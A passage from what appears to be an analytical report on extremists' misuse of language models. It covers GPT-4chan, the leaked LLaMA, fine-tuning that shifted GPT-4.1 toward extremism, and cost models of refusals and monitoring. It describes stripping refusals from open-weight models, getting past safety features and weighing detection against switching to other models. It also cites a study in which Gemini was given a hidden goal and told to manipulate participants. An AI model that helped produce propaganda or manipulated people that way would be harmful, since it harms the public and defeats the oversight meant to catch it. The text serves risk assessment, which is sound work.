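Kilcher also published the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People downloaded it more than 1,400 times before the site disabled access, and by then others had posted copies elsewhere. Koblentz-Stenzler monitored far-right forums between April and July 2023 for *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and found users still sharing the model about a year after Hugging Face disabled access.

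Later that month, hundreds of researchers and developers signed a statement condemning the bots. Kilcher had already told an early critic, the AI safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner, that nobody had shown a concrete harm, and that anyone could have done the same with GPT-2 or the original GPT-J. The second argument, about uplift, is fairly strong for a skilled programmer who already has the posts, but weaker for everyone else. The project took Kilcher about three months, and as The Gradient argued, publishing the finished model spared others much of that work.

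The collection of posts can also be used to retrain newer models. A hobbyist announced in *GPT4chan Series Release* two models trained on 4chan posts, one based on Llama 3.1 and the other on a newer Mistral model. The hobbyist left out /pol/, but someone with worse intentions could include it. Anyone who keeps a set of extremist texts only has to fine-tune each new open-weight generation on it to benefit from the developer's improvements.

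### The leaked LLaMA

Meta announced its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, a 4chan user posted a link to the full model. *'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023) describes how other users shared guides to running it and had substantially modified it within two weeks of the leak. Some of the resulting chatbots repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Others played caricatures of people the users despised, such as a young left-wing activist, or wrote graphic scenes of violence. Meta asked for the download link to be removed, but altered versions kept circulating.

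The evidence comes largely from screenshots that users chose to post, so it does not show how often the chatbots produced such text or how their makers had changed them. Users made some of the chatbots with Character.AI, a commercial service, rather than LLaMA.

Siegel also reports users' claims that they had bypassed several of LLaMA's safety features, though the model probably had few to bypass. In a letter to Meta, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) complained of "seemingly minimal protections" and noted that LLaMA would produce antisemitic answers and a scam letter that ChatGPT refused to write. The episode is therefore good evidence of how quickly amateurs can adapt a capable model, but not of how well safety training withstands their efforts.

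According to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023), supporters of open research expected the leak to push developers to add safeguards. Meta did train Llama 2 and Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests. But those safeguards would not have stopped the 4chan users for long, since anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply.

### Economics texts that changed other answers

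Kilcher and the 4chan users wanted offensive output, but fine-tuning can also make a model more extreme when nothing in the training texts is extreme. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) found this effect in GPT-4.1.

Graham and colleagues had a Claude model answer 200 economics questions three times, from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were dry and defensible, and named no parties or politicians. A second set of 62 questions covered practical business matters, such as whether a company should issue bonds or borrow from a bank. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each version of the answers.

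They then gave every copy 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, such as race science and white nationalism, and 85 designed to draw out extreme left-wing views, such as support for revolutionary violence. They ran each prompt three times, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme). These are the average scores.

| Texts used for fine-tuning | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
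|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Academic, right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Academic, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Academic, left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Business, right-leaning | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Business, balanced | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Business, left-leaning | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The largest increases were from 0.09 to 0.39 in the right-wing score and from 0.11 to 0.37 in the left-wing score. The political slant of the texts explains only part of these increases. Balanced business texts alone raised the right-wing score by 0.13, so the right-leaning slant added the remaining 0.17. Balanced academic texts accounted for 0.11 of the 0.26 increase in the left-wing score. Right-leaning academic texts raised the right-wing score no more than balanced ones did, and they also raised the left-wing score.

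Graham and colleagues note that the balanced texts also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, because it already leaned left. That could explain the higher right-wing score but not why balanced academic texts doubled the left-wing one. They cite earlier findings that almost any fine-tuning can weaken safety training, which probably explains the rest.

A separate test provides better evidence that ideology spreads beyond economics. Graham and colleagues asked the retrained models about ten other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Training on right-leaning academic texts moved the average score 0.19 to the right, and training on left-leaning ones moved it 0.17 to the left. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Weaker safety training alone would not explain why the two copies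 of the model moved in opposite directions.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model write as the kind of person who would produce such texts, and that it keeps writing as that person on other subjects. People who defend free markets also tend to hold certain views on crime, and a model can learn that association in pre-training. The strongest result, which fits this explanation, came from a copy fine-tuned on 100 answers about musical taste that favored country music. It scored 0.65 on the right-wing prompts.

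The scores are weak evidence about ordinary use because many of the prompts were leading questions. The judge was also GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues confirmed the results on the ten subjects with three other judge models, but do not report the same check for the extremity scores. A high score also does not necessarily mean that the content is extremist. For example, a claim about race and intelligence can be extreme without presenting hostile action as necessary.

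Some answers can be very extreme even when the average score is 0.39. In another experiment, Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on explanatory pages from right-leaning think tanks, and the share of answers scoring at least 0.7 rose from 0.4 to 24.7 per cent. Fine-tuning on pages from left-leaning think tanks raised it to 5.1 per cent.

A company could produce such a model by accident. If it fine-tuned a chatbot on its own financial advice, it would probably test the chatbot on finance and perhaps on general ability. Neither test would reveal the problem, since scores on a standard mathematics test stayed within one percentage point for all the economics copies. To find it, the company would have to test the chatbot on political subjects absent from the training texts. Mixing in an equal number of neutral examples removed most of the rightward shift on other subjects but only about half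 of the leftward one.

Graham and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all their texts passed OpenAI's moderation check. A developer that sells fine-tuning therefore also gives up some control over disposition, although it can still shut down a customer's copy. The shifts were smaller on Gemma 3, an open-weight model. Right-leaning texts moved it 0.04 to the right, and left-leaning texts moved it 0.09 to the left. Balanced texts moved it 0.06 to the right, further than the right-leaning texts did, so only the leftward result clearly supports the claim about slant.

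### How long does a closed model's refusal last?

If a closed model refuses to use a new ability for extremists, they can wait for an open-weight model to gain the same ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated this delay from general capability scores published by Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

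On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

How long an ability takes to reach open-weight models depends on when closed models gain it. Suppose a new open-weight model comes out every three months and is two months behind closed models at release. An ability that closed models gained exactly two months before a release appears in that release, but one they gained a day later doesn't appear until the next, a delay of almost five months. The average delay is three and a half months, close to the average gap of four months that Epoch AI has measured on its own index since January 2026.

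Removing the new model's refusals adds little to this delay. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have removed refusals within days of a model's release, even from large models, though it is not publicly known whether the newest models are more resistant. A closed model's refusals therefore keep a new ability from a determined group for perhaps two to six months.

The wait could be longer in practice. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public benchmarks may therefore understate how far behind open-weight models are. The gap also changes. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at nearly ten months in December 2024 and two to three and a half months more recently.

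Few people could run the leading open-weight model themselves. It has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, nearly a hundred times as much as a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Someone with only a laptop must wait for a much smaller model to catch up, or for somebody to offer an altered copy of the large one as an online service.

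Open-weight models can already write convincing short propaganda. In 2022, experts could barely tell a fine-tuned GPT-3's paragraphs from the Islamic State's, and open-weight models passed GPT-3 long ago. A closed model's refusals may still deter casual users who wouldn't bother to find another model, but they can't stop established extremist groups from generating such material. The few months that open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones matter for abilities that are still new, such as sustaining long, persuasive conversations with many people at once.

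Developers can also limit a model's capability before they publish it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working software exploits. This would be harder for propaganda, because writing a persuasive leaflet for an established extremist movement takes much the same skill as writing one for a charity. A developer could remove extremist texts from the training data, but users could restore a movement's slang by fine-tuning the model.

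### The case for publishing weights

Much of the research on extremist content depends on open-weight models. Nikolaev and Mattheis used them to search 200,000 documents, and all six models in XGUARD were open-weight. Published weights also stay the same, so other researchers can repeat an experiment years later. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their main results depend on a version of GPT-4.1 that OpenAI may not keep available.

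Privacy is another reason. A moderator or youth worker can use a model on their own computer to analyse messages that name real people, without sending those messages to a company. They can also adapt the model to their work, which helps if a closed model refuses to discuss extremist text at all.

Moderators need software that recognises hateful posts, and developers can train it on synthetic examples. Kilcher defended releasing GPT-4chan partly for this reason. The Gradient accepted that the model could be useful for such research, but listed four earlier projects that had generated hate speech to improve detection without releasing a model trained to write it. Kilcher could have given researchers access on request.

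Open release also reduces dependence on a few suppliers. The senators who criticised Meta conceded that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralising power among the benefits of open weights. This matters especially for extremism because governments and researchers define it differently. If all capable models were closed, a few companies would decide for everyone which political texts a model may write.

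The main argument against open release is that it can't be undone. How much this matters depends on what the new model adds to those already available. One more open-weight model makes little difference to the supply of extremist leaflets, but the first to give reliable help with a weapon could make a large difference. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor open-weight models and act as they improved. These models have become far more capable since then, so that conclusion needs to be reconsidered for each new ability.

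Sharing weights only with approved researchers is a compromise that a single leak can undo, as happened when LLaMA leaked and became available to everyone. Letting researchers use a model through an API is safer, but they then can't examine or retrain it freely.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers assess the worst case by testing what an open-weight model does after malicious fine-tuning. For extremist content, developers would need to measure how well a retrained copy writes propaganda and compare the results with those from retrained copies of open-weight models people already have.

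## What have extremists produced with these models so far?

Public reports show extremists using language models to translate propaganda, draft manifestos and pledges of allegiance, and occasionally write a passage for a magazine. Most of the known output is short and fairly ordinary. It is hard to tell whether the output improved as the models did, because the reports almost never identify which version of a model was used.

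### Guides, newsreaders and translations

After the 4chan bot of 2022 and the altered LLaMA chatbots of early 2023, the next well-documented cases came from supporters of the Islamic State. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke date these supporters' first experiments to around 2023. In August 2023, the Qimam Electronic Foundation, an unofficial outlet specialising in technology, published advice on using ChatGPT safely.

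A young Singaporean had pledged allegiance to an "ISIS chatbot" a month earlier, according to *Issuance of Orders Under Internal Security Act*, from Singapore's Internal Security Department. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since many of the Islamic State's bots on the messaging app Telegram follow fixed rules.

In March 2024, after the group's attack on a concert hall in Moscow, a supporter circulated a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader. Other supporters argued about whether their religion allowed the use of tools trained on unbelievers' data. The makers of later videos blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a ban on depicting living beings. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, found that the format never became routine. Far-right users also made AI images and songs, but Pieslak, in *Assessing the Role of GAI Music in the Context of Extremism*,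 found only 158 plays for one such song. Pieslak found no jihadist AI music, whereas Baele reports synthetic jihadist chants.

Translation may be the most useful application so far. In 2014 and 2015 the Islamic State relied on people who knew the right languages, but its supporters now use chatbots for some of this work. The terrorism researcher Sara Harmouch writes in Asia Times that the United Nations reported in July 2025 that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, had used AI to translate its messages into several languages. A translated sermon still has a human author, so readers have less reason to doubt its authority than if a model had composed it, and they may never learn that a model translated it.

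### A pledge and two manifestos

Some individuals have used chatbots to generate texts that an organisation would probably want a person to write. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Risk of self-radicalisation among vulnerable individuals*, describes a 17-year-old, detained in September 2024, who had used a chatbot to generate a pledge of allegiance to the Islamic State and a manifesto for an attack. The ministry does not name the chatbot.

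In the better-known case, from Finland, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala on 20 May 2025 after emailing a manifesto to a newspaper. The following month, *Prompted to Harm* (Solea, 2025) described the manifesto as "allegedly written with the aid of ChatGPT", and DW later stated this as fact. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* instead cites same-day reports that the attacker claimed in the manifesto to have used ChatGPT in planning the attack. Police later found hundreds of searches or queries involving AI, some of them about manifestos. The public evidence does not show whether he had a chatbot write the manifesto or only asked it what a manifesto should contain.

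The manifesto is also a borderline example of extremist content. *AI at the Centre* (Baumgartner, 2025) treats the attack as misogynist extremism but notes that the attacker was not an avowed incel. The attacker gave two reasons for choosing girls, that they were easier targets and that the idea of hurting them was pleasant. Neither reason presents violence as necessary to any group's survival or success, which Berger's definition requires.

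ChatGPT may not have added much either, since most teenagers could write a short manifesto themselves and Breivik wrote a long one without a language model. Two months after the attack, OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged that the attacker had used ChatGPT, according to Baumgartner.

### The Islamic State's advice on AI

In June 2025, *Voice of Khorasan*, the English-language magazine of the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, published an article calling AI an individual religious duty. The publisher soon withdrew that label, reportedly after other jihadist groups ridiculed it, but kept the article's practical advice. The next issue had another article on AI.

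Broekaert and Clarke found the advice shallow. It dealt mostly with privacy and security, and it mentioned translation and media campaigns without going into detail. One suggestion was to ask a chatbot for religiously acceptable business ideas, such as modest fashion.

They also report that Pangram, a detection tool, classified one passage as entirely AI-generated. A detector's result on a single paragraph is not proof. If the result is correct, this is a rare example of an extremist group publishing a model's prose in its own magazine. The passage was mainly about hackers, spyware and surveillance. Safety training would probably not have stopped a model from writing it, because a request for a paragraph on why people should learn about AI is harmless.

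The magazine ran its advice alongside a gory memoir of the battle of Mosul. Nobody outside the group knows whether it used a model to help write the memoir, but the contrast between the two pieces fits the idea that extremists first use models for routine writing.

### Shared prompts and subscriptions

By 2026 some extremists were using chatbots in a more organised way. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) describes sovereign citizens working together on X and Telegram. They shared prompts and links to their chatbot conversations, worked out how to get the answers they wanted, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. These observations came from researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that monitors online threats (not the Chinese company that makes Kimi).

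By 2026, some also promoted Freemanbot, a chatbot that gives sovereign citizens legal advice. In 2020, McGuffie and Newhouse had obtained a single paragraph of sovereign-citizen argument from GPT-3.

DW reports that extremists in general share prompts and subscriptions, but Neves reports this only for sovereign citizens. Moonshot observed Islamic State supporters asking each other for advice on "dark" language models, which criminals sell without safeguards. Broekaert and Clarke found users on Islamic State's own chat server recommending models that run on a person's own computer, because no company can then report the questions to the police.

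These preferences affect which model generation each movement uses. People who split a ChatGPT subscription get a recent closed model and accept that OpenAI can see their requests. Islamic State supporters have more to fear from surveillance, so they may settle for a weaker model whose use nobody monitors.

### Did the output improve with the models?

The table lists the main cases involving text, with the model where it is publicly known.

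| Date | Output | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Posts by the 4chan bot | GPT-J |
| 2023 | Chatbots made by 4chan users | LLaMA and others |
| By September 2024 | Pledge and manifesto in Singapore | Not named |
| May 2025 | Manifesto in Pirkkala | ChatGPT, version not named |
| June 2025 | Passage in *Voice of Khorasan* | Not named |
| Reported July 2025 | Al-Shabaab's translations | Not named |
| Reported June 2026 | Freemanbot's legal advice | Not named |

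The model is known only in the first two cases, where people altered an open-weight model and discussed it openly. The name "ChatGPT" does not narrow down the model much, because OpenAI has run the service on a succession of models since GPT-3.5. The outputs are also too different to rank, so comparing a manifesto from 2025 with a forum post from 2022 would not show which model was better.

The effort required did fall. To make the 4chan bot, Kilcher had to fine-tune a model on three years of forum posts, while the teenager in Singapore used a ready-made chatbot. This is probably more because newer models follow plain instructions than because of any improvement in their prose.

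### Efficiency or transformation?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret this limited record. Baele describes two opposing views, both deliberately exaggerated. In the alarming one, AI lets extremists use fewer staff to mass-produce propaganda, hold long personal conversations with recruits and reach readers in many languages. It also helps with other activities, such as blackmail. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, comes close to this view, calling generative AI a "force multiplier" for terrorist propaganda.

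In the reassuring diagnosis, new laws, companies' commercial interests and better detection gradually contain the problem, and extremists make only limited use of the technology. Baele thinks both diagnoses exaggerate how revolutionary AI is. Baele expects both extremists and states to gain power from it, because each new misuse gives governments a reason to expand surveillance, and extremists then adapt. For now, Baele finds extremists' use of AI "sporadic and disjointed". Most of the examples behind that judgement date from 2022 to 2024, before *Voice of Khorasan* published its advice.

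Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) make the main sceptical case in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*. They accept that AI makes propaganda faster and cheaper to produce but doubt that this will win many more recruits, because people filter what they read through their existing beliefs and friendships. Terrorists also have to compete harder for attention, since everyone else can produce more content too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, CSIS, another American think tank, likewise expects the effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

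The sceptics also expect some groups to keep writing their ideological material themselves. A movement that reveres scripture and learned clerics could lose its followers' respect by publishing a chatbot's theology. Harmouch found some evidence of this attitude on al-Qaeda-linked channels, where users argued that relying on AI for religious research showed ignorance.

However, this argument applies mainly to organisations with a reputation to protect. The teenager in Singapore had a chatbot write even something as personal as a pledge of allegiance. Even these organisations risk losing respect only if readers notice that they used AI, and readers may not notice.

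Wells compares extremists with organised criminals, who have adopted AI faster. Many tools are free and easy to use, so a lack of skill or money does not fully explain the difference. Moderators are also unlikely to be blocking most AI-generated propaganda, since they struggle to remove other propaganda. Ideological objections may be part of the reason, but Wells also suggests that extremists may find their existing methods good enough. The gap could narrow if, as Neves argues, people who belong to both criminal and extremist networks are passing on what they know.

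Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism agrees with most of the sceptics' reasoning but draws a different conclusion. Terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and Hadley points out that an open-weight model with its safety training removed is all three. He adds that court cases reflect what people did months or years earlier, and include only conduct that led to a charge. In May 2026, for example, Indian investigators filed charges over a car bombing in Delhi the previous November, alleging that an engineer in the cell had researched explosives with ChatGPT. If use doubled every six months and cases took a year to become public, public cases would reflect only a quarter of current use.

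The lag matters less for propaganda than for attack planning, because propaganda has to reach readers to work and researchers can often see it soon after publication, while a plan can stay secret until an arrest. Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI. That count reflects a reported shift from propaganda towards attack planning, and it is a poor guide to how much extremist writing models produce.

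The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. ADF Magazine (2026) quotes Hadley as saying earlier that terrorists were using AI to speed up what they already did rather than to revolutionise their capabilities.

### Text that nobody notices

Synthetic propaganda can be public and still go unrecognised. Experts struggled to recognise even GPT-3's imitations of the Islamic State, and the known cases were identified mostly because the writer mentioned using AI, investigators looked into it, or the prose sounded like a chatbot's. As models improve, the number of recognised cases could therefore stay flat while use grows. For example, if extremists published 1,000 synthetic posts in 2023 and researchers recognised 20 per cent of them, the researchers would count 200. They would count 200 again in 2026 if the number of posts had risen to 10,000 but they recognised only 2 per cent.

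One of the few available percentages has the same problem. Wells cites an analysis that found AI-generated content in about 2 per cent of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025. If the analysts could identify only content that looked artificial, they would have missed ordinary-looking posts written by a chatbot.

Some evidence does not depend on identifying which texts a model wrote. Mass production should increase the total amount of extremist material, but Wells found little sign of a surge by September 2025. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI-assisted propaganda and translation had brought larger audiences or more recruits. These findings count against the alarming view, but propagandists could be producing the same amount as before with much less work.

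Counts of extrem
ist AI use also depend on who is looking. Moonshot's researchers see what people post on the channels they monitor, but a private conversation with a chatbot may be visible only to its developer or the police. If more researchers look for AI use, they will find more of it even if the actual amount stays the same.

As more people use chatbots, more investigations will turn up chat histories by coincidence. If half of all teenagers used chatbots, about half of those arrested for extremist offences would have a chat history, even if chatbots had played no part in any of the cases. Saltman and Gilmour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call for research that compares extremists' use of AI with similar activity without it. Researchers studying propaganda, for example, could compare how far a group's AI-translated statements spread with how far its human-translated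 ones did.

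## How should capability growth enter a misuse risk assessment?

A more capable model adds to the risk from extremist content only if it removes something that was holding extremists back. Writing propaganda may not have been the main obstacle, since many groups produced plenty of it before language models existed. Assessors therefore need to consider what the new model changes at each step between the person who wants a text and the people who read it.

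### From the writer to the reader

As a rough guide:

extra harm = people who want the content × extra usable texts each can produce × readers per text × effect on each reader

"Extra" means beyond what those people could produce without the model, so the second term depends on both what they can already do and what the model adds.

| Link in the chain | Question for the hypothetical town | What a better model changes |
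|---|---|---|
| Who wants the content | How many of the old families want a campaign against the newcomers? | Little, though an easy tool may attract people who would not otherwise have bothered |
| What they can already produce | Can they write the leaflets themselves, or with an older model? | Nothing at first, but it raises the starting point for judging the next model |
| What the model adds | Can they now write more, faster or in more languages? | A lot |
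| How much reaches readers | How many accounts do they have, and how strict are the moderators? | Usually little |
| What it does to readers | Does anyone change their mind, or act? | Something in ordinary politics, but nobody knows for extremism |

Suppose the old families write 50 posts a week by hand and 40 people see each one, for 2,000 views. A model lets them write 500 posts a week, but the local forum limits them to 100. They now get 4,000 views, so writing ten times as many posts has only doubled the views. If the same 40 people see every post, the campaign has not reached anyone new.

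Distributing extremist content is often harder than writing it. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts can cost more than writing the posts. But a better model may also help a little with distribution. Platforms often find coordinated accounts because those accounts post the same text, and a model can word every post differently. Technology companies also share digital fingerprints of known terrorist material, but Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, warns that newly generated material can evade that system.

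### Is capability a ceiling?

A misuse risk assessment can combine capability with disposition by treating capability as a ceiling. A model can't write a better leaflet than its capability allows, and its disposition determines how much of that capability a particular user gets. This approach works well for one model answering one request. It also explains why greater capability doesn't by itself increase harm.

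The argument is less reliable when people can choose between models. Suppose a closed model could write a leaflet rated nine out of ten but refuses, while an open-weight model writes one rated seven. People who want the leaflet get the seven, and they still would if the closed model's successor could write a ten but also refused. An open-weight model that wrote an eight would make more difference to them, although it would be less capable than either closed model.

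People can also improve a model's output. The Islamic State paragraphs that experts found convincing in 2022 probably came from GPT-3 and a knowledgeable editor together, so the model's own ability did not limit their quality. A more capable model also matters only if writing skill was scarce, and better-written leaflets add little if readers already accept clumsy ones.

Capability growth doesn't predict how willing a model is to produce extremist content. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT and Claude models had become less willing to argue for extreme positions while Gemini had become more willing. Willingness is also a poor guide to results. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often it changed people's minds. An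 assessor therefore needs to measure both willingness and results. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so its maximum capability is the safer basis for judging the worst case. Willingness deserves more weight for a closed model.

### Extremist text is already plentiful

The main objection to worrying about better models is that extremists already have more propaganda than anyone could read. Anyone who wants a manifesto can find one, and real manifestos have authority because people acted on them. On this view, another thousand synthetic leaflets add almost nothing.

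The objection is strong for general texts in widely spoken languages, but weaker when a text has to be new. An archive of old leaflets won't cover last night's council vote, but a model can write a leaflet about it by morning, while people in the town are still discussing it. This speed matters most to small groups that have no writers on call.

A movement may also lack material in some languages, with thousands of texts in Arabic or English and very few in Somali. Al-Shabaab's reported use of AI was for translation. Musser writes that awkward phrasing and badly translated idioms have often exposed foreign propagandists. A model that avoids these mistakes improves the quality of propaganda as well as increasing its quantity.

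The best reply to the objection is that language models can hold personal conversations, which no stock of finished texts can provide. A human recruiter can respond when a stallholder says that the newcomers are good customers, but can talk to only a few people at a time. In the experiments on ordinary politics, conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions more than single messages did. However, a recruiter's chatbot can only reach people who are willing to talk to it, and none of those experiments tested recruitment into extremism.

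Both sides of this debate also need to say what they are comparing the model with. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy on severe risks, describes the danger levels for misuse in terms of harm beyond "a baseline without generative AI". But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are as capable and have weaker safeguards.

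That reasoning is sound for one release but can mislead over many. If each of ten successive releases makes propagandists 5 per cent more productive than the best model already available, each developer can fairly call its contribution small, but together the ten releases raise productivity by 63 per cent. Anthropic promises a better approach in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. An assessment of extremist content should likewise report both the absolute risk and how much the model adds to the risk from existing models.

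### What does a post cost?

The argument about cost is the easiest to put into numbers. Musser compared paying people to write short social media posts with paying them to review posts that a model has written:

cost of a post written by hand = *w* ÷ *L*

cost of a usable post from a model = (*w* ÷ (*αL*) + *IC*) ÷ *p*

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *L* is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, and *α* is how many times faster a person can generate and review a post than write one. *IC* is the cost of running the model for one post, and *p* is the share of the model's posts that are usable, perhaps after light editing. Dividing by *p* accounts for the cost of the posts the propagandist rejects.

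| Parameter | Musser's range | Midpoint | Where the range came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 | Reports on Russian operations, 2014 to 2022 |
| *L* | 5 to 25 | 15 | The same kind of reports |
| *α* | 2 to 10 | 6 | Studies of programmers using AI |
| *IC* | $0.0006 to $0.024 | about $0.01 | Developers' prices in 2023, with a margin for people running their own models |

At the midpoints of the ranges, a post written by hand costs 5.47 ÷ 15, or about 36 cents. Generating and reviewing one costs 5.47 ÷ 90 plus one cent, or about 7 cents, before allowing for rejects. The model saves money if more than about 19 per cent of its posts are usable. Musser instead drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges and got an average threshold of 25 per cent, with 95 per cent of results between 12 and 51 per cent.

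The next table applies the midpoints to a campaign of 10 million posts.

| How the posts are written | Cost per usable post | Cost of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 36.5 cents | $3.65 million |
| Model, 25% usable | 28.3 cents | $2.83 million |
| Model, 75% usable | 9.4 cents | $0.94 million |
| Model, 100% usable | 7.1 cents | $0.71 million |
| Model, nobody checks the posts | 1 cent | $0.10 million |

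These figures are historical and describe paid propagandists, not volunteers. If the old families are unpaid for their writing, they save time rather than money. With *α* at 6 and 75 per cent of posts usable, an hour of their work produces four and a half times as many posts as before.

The formula is more useful for showing which improvements matter. Once a model is fairly reliable, better writing saves little. Raising the share of usable posts from 75 to 100 per cent saves a little over 2 cents a post, compared with the 27 cents already saved by switching from human writers to a model that is 75 per cent reliable. Cheaper models save even less, because running the model costs only one cent per attempt and most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's time. The next large saving comes when propagandists trust a model enough to stop checking its posts, or to have another model check them.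 An assessor should therefore check how often a new model makes embarrassing mistakes, as well as how good its best posts are.

### Refusals and monitoring in the cost model

The share *p* accounts for refusals as well as bad writing, much like the usable-output calculation in the earlier comparison of two models. In that invented example, *p* would be 24 per cent for the older model and 18 per cent for the newer one, which wrote better but refused more. At Musser's midpoints, the older model's posts would cost 29 cents each and the newer one's 39 cents, so the newer model's refusals would seem to be just enough to make it more expensive than writing by hand.

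But the formula assumes that a refusal takes as long to review as a draft, when a glance is enough. If refusals took no time to review, each usable post would cost 12 cents from the newer model and 24 cents from the older one. The order reverses because the reviewer spends less time on bad drafts from the newer model. A high refusal rate is therefore a weak economic barrier against someone who can keep asking.

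Each repeated request gives the developer another chance to detect misuse. Musser models this by adding *Pλ* to the cost of each attempt, where *λ* is the chance that the developer detects misuse from one output and *P* is the cost of regaining access after a ban. Musser puts *P* at half an hour to two hours of wages. If 75 per cent of posts are usable and the only alternative is writing by hand, the developer would need to detect about 4 per cent of outputs before the propagandist gave up on the model.

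Monitoring deters much less when an open-weight model is nearly as good. Switching from a closed model with 75 per cent usable posts to an open-weight one with 70 per cent would add only 0.7 cents a post at the midpoints, or about $67,000 over 10 million posts. Monitoring can't cost the propagandist more than that, because switching would then be cheaper. Musser gives $740,000 for this case, which looks too high, since Musser also puts the maximum below $250,000 even when the open-weight model is only 90 per cent as good. Either cost is small for a state, but not for a handful of volunteers.

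The cost model covers only the writing. If writing made up a third of a campaign's costs, a 74 per cent saving on it would cut the total by about a quarter. Propagandists also may not choose the cheapest method. Musser points out that analysts expected a wave of Russian deepfakes years before such images became common, and suggests that ease of use affects adoption more than capability does. Extremists have been slow to change methods that work, so a more convenient app could affect their adoption more than a better model.

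### How long does a test result last?

A failed test does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may have used poor prompts or stopped too early. Someone else might succeed by fine-tuning the model or giving it better tools. A measured score is therefore a lower bound on ability, provided that the judges scored the answers correctly. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out an ability than its own testers do, and says it tries to compensate by testing models with extra computing power and tools.

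A persuasion experiment gives a lower bound only in this limited sense, because laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary life. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) gives this warning about Google DeepMind's own results.

A score also goes out of date. The next release, or an unannounced update, may be more capable or more likely to comply with extremist requests. Even an open-weight model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same, as people find better ways to fine-tune it. Google allows for some of this by setting "alert thresholds" below its danger levels. If a danger level were 60 points on some test and models typically gained 10 points between assessments, an alert at 50 would give warning before a model reached 60 unnoticed.

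Developers do not repeat every assessment at every release. Google requires a new assessment of a later model version if its capabilities have grown materially and the growth could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. To decide, it looks at features such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, and may run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. General benchmarks could miss a gain in persuasiveness. In the UK experiments, the newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, though probably no larger. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release, but promises a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model.

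Testing persuasion with people at every release would be expensive. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either read slanted information cards or had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, and in one version also told it to use manipulative techniques. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, including with money.

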